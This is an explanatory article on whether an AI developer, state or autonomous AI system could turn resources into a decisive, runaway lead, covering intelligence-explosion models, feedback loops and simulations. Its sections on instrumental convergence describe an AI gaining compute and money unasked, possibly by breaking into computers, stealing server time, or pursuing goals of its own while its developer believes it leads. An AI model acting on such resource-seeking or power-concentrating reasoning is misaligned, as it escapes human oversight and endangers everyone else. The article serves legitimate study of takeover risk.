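# Can an AI developer or AI system turn extra resources into a decisive lead?

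## The argument, step by step

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a runaway advantage is a lead that helps its holder get further ahead. A company, state or AI system that is ahead of its rivals uses its better AI to gain money, chips and data, then uses these to build still better AI, and the gap widens until nobody else can close it. Some researchers think one actor could become able to overrule all the others this way. Others expect the process to stall, or expect rivals to keep up much as they have with most earlier technologies.

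The oldest part of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Writers now use "intelligence explosion" to mean very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

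Good was writing about a machine that leaves human intelligence behind, and he wanted one built early because he thought human survival depended on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for one actor leaving every other actor behind. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, quotes his definition, which requires a lead in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". It then adds an economic counterpart. A *decisive economic advantage* is a state of competition in which feedback keeps widening an economic gap between a leader and a follower, and the follower cannot close it. It is a capacity for dominance, which the leader may choose not to use.

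### Five premises

To get from a modest lead to a decisive one, five things have to be true.

1. Capability brings in resources. An actor with better AI gains more money, chips, data or other inputs than it would have had otherwise.
2. Resources speed up capability gains. Those inputs make the next improvement in AI arrive sooner or turn out larger.
3. The gain from each round outweighs the growing difficulty of the next.
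4. Rivals cannot copy the leader or catch up as fast as the leader advances.
5. The resulting gap is enough to override everyone else.

Any one of these five steps can fail while the others hold. A model can be very valuable to its users but earn its developer little if competition drives the price down. Heavy spending can achieve little if something other than money is scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human researchers, data, and chips for each of the several jobs that AI development requires as possible bottlenecks.

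Progress can also become harder faster than the AI becomes better. This is usual in industry. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady improvement has taken an ever-growing research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. A machine that can design a better machine will not set off an explosion if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, a possibility Good overlooked when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

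A leader whose progress accelerates still does not get further ahead if its rivals accelerate with it. They may do so through *diffusion*, the spread of a leader's methods by publication, imitation, staff moves, theft or training on the leader's outputs. A huge technical lead also does not necessarily give one actor the advantage. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a commentary on Bostrom's chapter about decisive advantage, points out that all the copies of an AI together might outperform the rest of humanity while working for many different owners.

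If the premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion would have a chance of about 33 per cent. But they are not independent, because accepting the third premise in a strong form gives more reason to accept the fourth and fifth. When progress speeds up, a rival who is a few months behind is further behind in capability. For this reason, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects AI-driven AI research to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

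### Who might hold the lead

Writers apply the argument to three sorts of actor, and "resources" means something different for each.

For an AI system acting on its own, the first resource is computing power, which it needs to run and to make more copies of itself. Money matters because the system can use it to rent machines and pay people. In the longer run, what it needs comes down to the basic physical resources of space, time, energy and matter.

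A company needs revenue and investment to pay for chips, data centres, electricity, training data and staff. Those are enough to lead the AI industry but not to outproduce the rest of the world, because most production also takes factories, vehicles and tools. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay from the research group Forethought, considers what a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI would have to do. It puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of equipment and had nine months before rivals caught up, that equipment would need to double every month to pass the world total, reaching $512 trillion. The essay estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches human workers, so it rates the scenario plausible but unlikely. A later note in the essay raises the odds somewhat, because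 the AI would by then be well past human level.

A state can draw on a whole economy, including mines, power stations, workers and trading partners. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, but according to the same essay, if greater output brings faster growth, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. It would also have to stop its own firms from selling abroad the technology that lets others catch up, even though those sales would be profitable. A single company can more easily refuse such sales, but its government can tax it, regulate it or seize it.

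The three can overlap. A government may take over a company's project, and a developer may believe it holds the lead when its AI system, pursuing goals of its own, actually does.

### Why an AI would seek resources at all

It is obvious why companies want revenue and states want industry. It is less obvious why an AI system would want more resources, because its designers may have given it a goal that has nothing to do with wealth or power.

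The usual answer goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) imagined a robot with a single, harmless-seeming goal, to play good chess. More computing power would let it search more moves. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that more money would buy it chess books and tutors. A capable enough robot would therefore try to get both, even though nobody asked it to, and unless its designers took great care, it might break into computers or steal. It would also have reason to acquire resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them.

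Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point as the *instrumental convergence thesis*: some means are useful for almost any end, so many intelligent agents with different final goals are likely to pursue them. Resources are one such means. Bostrom gives reasons why even an AI with a small goal might keep acquiring them. It could use extra computing power to think faster and for longer, and extra matter to build backups and defences. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had made 32, provided that checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

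An agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if it has no easy way to gather or use them. Bostrom allows that the same may be true of an agent among rivals of similar power, where the strategic considerations are poorly understood. The thesis therefore gives a stronger reason to expect an AI to keep accumulating resources if it already has no serious competitor than if it is among equals.

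Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* challenges the more basic assumption that an AI system would seek resources at all. Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose, and finds that it would be biased towards preserving its present desires and leaving less to chance. But Gallow finds no reason to think the agent more likely than not to seek resources. A natural reply is that resources matter mainly for later choices, so a model has to include acquiring them now for use later. The dispute bears only on AI systems acting for themselves, since a firm that tells its AI to make money has already given it a motive to seek resources.

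### Three loops

Feedback can run through three different channels, and much of the later disagreement is about which of them is strong.

In the *software loop*, better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI, all on the same hardware. Similarly, a programmer who spends Monday automating a tedious chore has more time on Tuesday to automate the next one, on the same laptop. The developer doesn't have to go through a market, because the resource it gains from a more capable model is research labour, which is available in its own data centre as soon as the model runs.

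In the *investment loop*, better AI earns or attracts money, the money buys chips, and the chips yield better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop can describe a whole national economy or a single firm's revenue, and they think it is clearly operating in AI firms already. It is slower than the software loop because customers have to pay, factories have to make the chips, and someone has to supply the electricity.

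In the *data loop*, people using an AI give its maker data and experience, which help make the next version better and so attract more use. Navigation apps work this way. Each driver's phone reports the traffic, which improves the routes and attracts more drivers. Sytsma calls a close relative of this loop the deployment flywheel, and argues that it can widen a gap between two economies even if AI never speeds up AI research.

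### Compute, efficiency and how to measure them

AI development depends on *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into AI and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Developers use it in three ways. Training compute turns data into a finished model. Inference compute runs the model, whether it is answering a customer or working as an automated researcher. Experimental compute runs the trials in which researchers find out what works. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. So an AI that has ideas ten times as fast may still have to wait for chips to test them on.

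*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. It doubles when the same result takes half the compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as last year, and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Both figures are close to published estimates of yearly growth, though there is little public data on training compute since 2024. Multiplying the two is a simplification. Some evidence suggests that new methods help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a follower with few chips cannot get the full benefit of a leader's ideas even after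 copying them.

Economists measure how strongly one thing drives another by its *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more experimental compute brings 0.5 per cent more algorithmic improvement, the elasticity is 0.5. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. If the loops are strong enough together, they produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter mathematical case in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time. Hardly anyone expects that literally, and the term is generally used more loosely.

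Capability is the hardest quantity to measure. A common yardstick is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's data implies that ten times the training compute, with methods unchanged, adds about 15 points. The index doesn't directly measure money, research output or power, so an argument about runaway advantage has to show separately how gains on the index translate into them.

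### Three views and five questions

Researchers who accept this vocabulary still reach very different conclusions. Some think a single project could pull far ahead through software alone, by automating its own research before rivals can respond. Others think a project doesn't need such a rapid software advance, because money, chips and wide use can compound into a lead that rivals can't overcome. A third group thinks nobody stays far ahead for long, because methods leak, rivals invest, and the leader's next advance takes more resources than copying its last one.

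They differ mostly on five questions. How many times does algorithmic efficiency double each time cumulative research effort doubles? Researchers call this the returns to software research and write it as *r*. How much do more compute and data increase capability? How fast does capability turn into money, and money into working chips? How long do leads last? How large must a lead be before its holder can override everyone else?

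## When a head start grows, holds or shrinks

Whether a small lead turns into a large one depends on how strongly progress feeds on itself. One equation covers the main cases:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the level of AI, usually its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k scales that speed. The *growth exponent* p determines how much the speed changes when A changes. If A doubles, the speed stays the same when p is 0, doubles when p is 1 and quadruples when p is 2.

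### Two actors on the same path

Suppose a leader and a follower both follow this equation with the same k and p, neither copies the other, and the follower starts a little later. The follower then reaches every level later than the leader by the same amount of time. A five-week lead therefore remains five weeks, whatever the value of p.

The ratio of the leader's A to the follower's depends on how much A grows during the delay. With a three-month lead, the leader's A is 1.2 times the follower's if A doubles every year, twice the follower's if it doubles every three months, and about 8,000 times the follower's if it doubles every week.

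The growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, equals k·A^(p−1). When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and the ratio of the leader's A to the follower's shrinks towards 1. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays fixed. When p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and the ratio grows without limit. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the same three regimes and call the middle one a knife-edge.

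Falling stones are an example with p below 1. Without air resistance, a stone's speed rises with the square root of the distance it has fallen, so p is 0.5. If two stones are dropped from a high bridge a tenth of a second apart, then one second after the first drop they have fallen 4.9 and 4.0 metres, a ratio of 1.23. After two seconds they have fallen 19.6 and 17.7 metres, a ratio of 1.11. The gap has roughly doubled in metres but shrunk relative to the distance fallen.

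As an example with p above 1, take p = 2 and k = 1 per year, with the leader starting at A = 1 and the follower 0.1 year behind. After t years, the leader's level is 1/(1 − t) and the follower's is 1/(1.1 − t), so the leader's level is (1.1 − t)/(1 − t) times the follower's. The table compares this case with the same 0.1-year lead at lower values of p.

| Years from start | Ratio, p = 0.5 | Ratio, p = 1 | Leader's A, p = 2 | Follower's A, p = 2 | Ratio, p = 2 |
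|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |

At p = 2, nearly all the widening comes at the end of the year, and halfway through the lead still looks harmless. At one year the equation gives the leader an infinite A. In reality something would stop the growth first, such as a limit on software efficiency. The follower would then reach the same limit five weeks after the leader, and the gap would close unless the leader had used those five weeks to prevent it.

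*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* applies this arithmetic to national output. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. If both follow the p = 2 curve, the larger economy grows at a faster rate. In the essay's equation, British output has grown by only a seventh when American output goes to infinity. The equation leaves out trade and copying.

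Ratios also make sense only on some scales. They work for algorithmic efficiency but not for scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where tenfold compute adds a roughly constant 15 points. If efficiency counts the same as compute, a leader with 1.1 times the follower's efficiency is 0.6 points ahead. A leader with 11 times the follower's efficiency is about 16 points ahead, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Ord points out a similar problem in chess, where a steady rise in Elo rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

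### Where the growth exponent comes from

The value of p depends on how research works. Ord, like several other recent modellers, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = d·L^m·A^(1−b)

L is research labour and d is its productivity. The exponent m, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If m is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b, above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Under this equation, a fixed research staff cannot sustain even exponential growth.

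AI changes the outcome by supplying the labour itself. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI running on it, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = d·C^m·A^(1+m−b)

and therefore p = 1 + m − b.

The returns to software research, r, depend on the same two exponents, m and b. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, growth in L^m has to offset growth in A^b. Each doubling of labour therefore supports m/b doublings of A, so r = m/b. Cunningham and colleagues derive a way to measure r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

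Since p = 1 + m − b, p is above 1 exactly when m is greater than b. This is also when r is above 1, because p − 1 = b·(r − 1). So when AI does all the research, a head start grows as a ratio exactly when r is above 1. Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches the same relation in a model that divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Each has its own rate of return, and in the long run the lower one replaces r. More efficient AI researchers therefore can't make a lead grow indefinitely if the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress.

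The regimes are hard to tell apart near the threshold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) calculate that each doubling of software takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the one before. With m = 0.3 and r = 1.2, close to their central guesses, each doubling takes 3.4 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 29 times as long as the first. With r = 0.8 and the same m, each doubling takes 5 per cent more time, so the total time grows without limit. An observer who had seen only two or three doublings could easily mistake one case for the other.

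The exponent can also change as software improves. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software can't improve any further. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, r drops below 1 after the first five or six. A head start would grow as a ratio over those doublings and shrink over the rest.

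Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end sooner. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the compute that process needs, overall efficiency no more than doubles. An algorithm already at half its natural limit of efficiency can also double only once more.

### When one actor has more compute

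So far, the leader's only advantage has been a head start. Leaders usually also have more chips, which changes the result.

This is a new calculation from the research equation, not a published finding. It assumes that AI does all the research, that neither actor copies the other, that both start at the same efficiency, and that the leader always has c times the follower's compute. Compute enters the equation as C^m, so the follower takes c^m times as long as the leader to reach any given level. If the leader has twice the compute and m = 0.3, the follower takes 1.23 times as long. It needs nearly 15 months to reach the level the leader reaches in 12, and nearly five years to reach the level the leader reaches in four. The delay therefore keeps growing, unlike a pure head start, which stays the same length.

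When r is below 1, the ratio of the leader's algorithmic efficiency to the follower's tends to

c^(r/(1−r))

To see why, take c = 2. Twice the compute runs twice as many AI researchers, and their work eventually raises efficiency by a factor of 2^r. Higher efficiency lets the same chips run more researchers, who raise efficiency by a further factor of 2^(r²), and so on. Each round adds less than the one before, and the exponents r, r², r³, … add up to r/(1 − r).

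The table gives the limits for a leader with twice the compute. The last two columns show how far off those limits are, assuming that m = 0.3 and that the follower's efficiency at first grows at a rate that would double it every three months. "Halfway" means halfway on a logarithmic scale, so halfway to 16 times is 4 times.

| r | Limit of efficiency ratio | Limit of effective compute ratio | Follower's own improvement by the halfway point | Time to the halfway point |
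|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8.5-fold | 13 months |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 5,300-fold | 4.3 years |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 | 240 million-fold | 9.8 years |

A large gap therefore doesn't require r to be above 1. At r = 0.8, progress keeps slowing, yet a leader with twice its rival's compute still ends up with 16 times the efficiency. A head start alone would fade under the same conditions. Extra compute is different because it helps the leader in every round of research.

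The largest gaps may never occur, though. Davidson and Houlden guess that software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research. At r = 0.9, the follower has to improve by more than 8 orders of magnitude before the gap is halfway to its limit, so both actors could reach the maximum possible software improvement first.

The calculation counts compute only as a way to run AI researchers. If the leader also has twice as much compute for experiments, the gap is larger. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, with equal weight on thinking and experiments, the exponent doubles, and the limit at r = 0.8 rises from 16 to 256. Copying would tend to narrow the gap, but a leader that reinvests its income could increase c.

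### How long one round takes

With dA/dt = k·A^p, any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that not all faster-than-exponential growth does this. If dA/dt = A·log A, for example, A eventually outpaces every exponential but is still finite at every date. This could happen if the number of AI researchers grows with A and each one's productivity rises only in proportion to the logarithm of that number, as researchers use one another's findings.

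A head start still grows without limit on this path. With a lead of 0.1 year, the leader's A is 3.7 times the follower's when it reaches a million and 14 times when it reaches a trillion. A runaway ratio therefore requires a growth rate that rises without bound, but not an asymptote.

Ord's other main result concerns the *generation time*, the length of one round of the feedback loop. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a developer has to find an improvement, train or modify a model and put it to work before the next round can benefit. If every round takes the same time, A can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each step is, because only a finite number of rounds can happen in that time.

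An asymptote requires the rounds to shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, computers do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

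As long as each round needs a training run that takes weeks, a literal asymptote is therefore impossible. Training time also affects leads. Suppose each round takes six weeks, both actors follow the same schedule, and the leader is two weeks ahead. The leader has a better generation of AI for two weeks out of every six, and the actors are level for the other four. A leader 18 weeks ahead is always three generations ahead. If each generation doubles A, the leader's A stays eight times the follower's. The gap widens only if later generations multiply A by more than earlier ones or take less time.

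Training runs may well get shorter. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the training time of a leading model at about three months in March 2025. But a developer that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. By the note's rough central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises that to about six, because the developer uses one extra doubling to halve the length of its runs. Progress would therefore still speed up if it would have done so without retraining.

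Retraining slows the explosion more if full automation arrives while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, the explosion takes 5 months without retraining, 10 months if training runs initially take 30 days, and 16 months if they initially take 100 days. Some improvements don't need a new training run, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run a finished model.

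Forethought's simulations let the explosion run to infinity, but Ord doubts that anyone can keep shortening the rounds. Some loops, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, already take seconds, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Developers could speed up each of these a lot before reaching some minimum time.

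If each round also multiplies A by about the same factor, Ord expects growth to accelerate while rounds are getting shorter, then settle into a very fast exponential, then flatten as A approaches a ceiling. The ratio of the leader's A to a follower's would grow during the acceleration, hold at its peak during the fast exponential, and shrink near the ceiling. If A doubled every month during the exponential phase, a three-month lead would give the leader eight times the follower's A.

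Measuring only part of the path can't confirm or rule out an asymptote. For example, growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, A is still finite at every date. Ord suggests that AI developers should have to report their generation times, because these limit how explosive growth can get.

### Reproduction numbers and shared research

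An outbreak of disease grows when each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for gains in AI research ability:

R = χ·a/σ

The gain a is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research. χ is the fraction of this benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

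Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, so a small improvement corresponds to a small proportional lead. In the research equation above, χ·a corresponds to m and σ to b. R then equals r, and the threshold is the same.

In this model, more compute, money or staff speeds up progress but doesn't move the threshold, because it speeds up the feedback and the rise in difficulty equally. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that R is above 1. R can also pass 1 without a visible jump in progress, because gains at first grow only slightly from cycle to cycle.

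The length of the cycle also limits how fast a lead can widen. A small gain can't multiply by more than R in each cycle, however large the research effort. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a 5 per cent lead needs at least ten months to become a 10 per cent lead.

R may stay above 1 only temporarily. Burtsev's simulations assume a ceiling on what the current research approach can achieve, and near that ceiling σ rises until R falls below 1. Even a short period above 1 leaves ability permanently higher than it would otherwise have been, and a breakthrough that raises the ceiling can start another such period.

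Feedback also speeds up progress below the threshold. In a scenario where R never reaches 1, artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as a chosen level of broad competence, arrives about 3 years earlier than without feedback. Superintelligence, defined as a level well above AGI, arrives 22 years earlier. The comparison is more useful than the dates because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration and took the baseline from surveys that put AGI around 2050.

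Burtsev then models several connected developers, so that one developer's improvement can also raise the productivity of others. The table compares three arrangements, again with illustrative numbers. Research effort is relative to a common baseline, and the delay is how long an improvement takes to feed back into research.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay | First AGI | From AGI to superintelligence |
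|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs, little sharing | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Open research, strong sharing | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition, uneven sharing | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 years | 4.4 years |

Competition brings AGI soonest, because rivals put in more effort. Open research has the shortest second stage despite the lowest effort. No open developer has an R above 1 on its own, but they improve one another's research enough to bring the group's R above 1. Among the closed labs, the leader starts with an R of 1 and the others start below 1, and the gaps between them gradually widen.

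Sharing can therefore speed everyone up while narrowing the gaps between them. Suppose two similar labs in Burtsev's equations, with delays ignored, each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Their shared progress has an R of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so it amplifies itself, while the gap between them has an R of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it shrinks. The same can happen when each lab could accelerate alone. If each lab gets 1.2 from its own work and 0.3 from the other's, shared progress has an R of 1.5 and the gap has an R of 0.9, so both labs accelerate and the follower still catches up.

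## The view that one project pulls away through software alone

People who think one project will pull away through the software loop expect it to keep its research to itself and move too fast for anyone a few months behind to respond.

### Effort divided by difficulty

The best-known version of this view comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

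rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In Bostrom's formula, doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance doubles the speed of improvement. He gave no units and called the formula merely qualitative.

At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve the AI. The AI does more of this work as it improves, until it contributes more than its developers and the rest of the world combined. Bostrom called this point the *crossover*. After it, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls. In the research equation, with AI doing all the work, recalcitrance falls as efficiency rises if and only if r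 is above 1.

In one of Bostrom's illustrations, steady human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months. Once the AI's own effort matches the human effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability rises a thousandfold within 18 months. Bostrom thought AI would probably take between minutes and a few years to go from human level to far beyond humanity's combined abilities, though he didn't exclude decades.

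He expected low recalcitrance around human level for several reasons. A single missing insight might be all that holds a system back. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A project could also rent far more computers once it had shown that its system worked.

Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, doubted that these easy gains would still be there, since developers would probably use them up on the way to human level. This has happened with reading, as developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text from the start. Grace also thought the argument didn't explain how a project would reach the crossover. If Google makes its search 10 per cent faster and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives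 only 1.0005 times as fast. This kind of feedback has little effect until a project supplies most of its own inputs, and more effort going into AI doesn't by itself bring a project to that point.

### Reinvesting intelligence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the same problem as one of investment. An AI can use its intelligence to become more intelligent, and the outcome depends on how much it gains in return. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on the small share of neutrons that uranium gives off after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

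The reactor example shows why software matters so much to this view, though Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as evidence about AI. If an AI has to wait for new chip factories before it can benefit from its ideas, it will improve slowly even if every idea leads to more than one new idea. It can avoid the wait by rewriting its own code, or by buying or stealing time on existing servers.

The evidence that the returns are high comes largely from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to evolve. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. This is indirect evidence about AI research, and Yudkowsky concedes that engineers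 won't face the same difficulties as natural selection did.

However, high returns do not guarantee a growing lead. The leading country hasn't left all others behind, because poorer countries can import its knowledge cheaply. Early humans did pull steadily further ahead of chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky points out that they could not have done so if their genetic improvements had kept spreading to chimpanzees.

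An AI project could pull away in the same way if its improvements stayed inside it. This is more likely if there are few leading projects, they don't publish their research, their AI systems are too different to use one another's improvements, and only the project that first gets the loop going knows of some basic advance. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and expected improvements to spread among many projects. Yudkowsky answered that high enough returns outweigh everything else. If a trick produced superintelligence five seconds after someone found it, a rival would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder would gain far more by using it than by selling it.

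One of those conditions looks less likely to hold now than in 2013. Most leading language models share a basic design, the transformer, so a rival can often use a good idea once it learns of it. A project's lead therefore depends more on keeping its ideas secret.

### A company staffed by AI researchers

Forethought's version of the argument starts after the crossover, so it skips the step that bothered Grace. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a company already has AI that can do every part of AI research and uses it internally. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review and that the company's compute stays fixed.

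The software loop then runs without human researchers. Experiments still need chips, so 900 times the labour does not make progress 900 times as fast. How much progress speeds up, and for how long, depends mainly on three inputs.

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
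| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |

Five researchers surveyed about the initial speed-up guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and their average implies about 10 times for software. Several other methods gave 15 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements. They estimate r from past research effort and its results, with several large adjustments.

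The distance to the limits involves the most guesswork. A person learns over a lifetime with roughly 10^24 calculations, and the simulation assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28. That leaves four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do, and the simulation uses a range of two to six. It adds another four to ten because AI could improve on human learning, for example by studying for the equivalent of thousands of years from much better material. These gains are far larger than any yet seen. The largest identified was about two orders of magnitude in three years, for models matching GPT-2.

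They ran the simulation repeatedly with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, r starts above 1, so progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while. They report the results in years of ordinary progress, with one year being the amount that compute and software together have recently delivered in a year. They assume software supplied half of that, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as usual to deliver three years of progress in one year.

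| Version of the simulation | At least 3 years in one year | At least 3 years in four months | At least 10 years in one year | At least 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With time to retrain models | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With AI speeding up research gradually beforehand | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The last version probably gives higher chances because it begins earlier, when returns are better and software has more room to improve. Progress is likely to average more than three times its usual speed over a year, and could average more than ten times. Davidson and Houlden don't expect it to reach 30 times without a new paradigm, since that would mean thirty years of progress in one year, which at recent rates would take 30 orders of magnitude.

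The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that even six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts into 30 million that think four times as fast and are considerably more capable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took seriously a still faster transition, lasting days.

The simulation leaves out growth in compute, which would speed progress up, and human delays, which would slow it down. It also assumes that past software trends would continue at a company whose hardware has stopped growing. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain may have come from better data and from a few methods that help more in larger training runs. If so, a company that can't enlarge its training runs should expect smaller gains from software than past trends imply.

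### How a few months become years

Davidson and Houlden simulate one company, but their results also show how large a lead could become. A follower that automates its research four months later and takes the same path stays four months behind, so the gap is whatever progress the leader has made in the last four months. Before automation, that is four months of ordinary progress. In the main version of the simulation, there is a 41 per cent chance that the gap reaches three years of ordinary progress at some point, and a 12 per cent chance that it reaches ten years.

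The value of a lead depends heavily on the initial speed-up. At the middle value of 8, a three-month lead is worth a year of ordinary progress, even if progress accelerates no further. Davidson and Houlden equate that year with a tenfold rise in effective compute, or about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a speed-up of 2, the same lead is worth only three months of ordinary progress, because the faster software just makes up for the lack of new compute.

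A follower that can see what the leader is doing can shorten the delay, so this view assumes that the leader's best work stays hidden. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. During that period, rivals can't use the model, train on its outputs or test it to find out what has become possible. A few months of private use makes little difference when progress is slow, but if the company makes a year's progress in those months, its public model may be several generations behind its private one.

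Automating the research would also remove some of the usual ways a company's methods leak. Human researchers change jobs, talk to friends and want to publish. Bostrom noted that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. The company would need fewer people who understood its methods.

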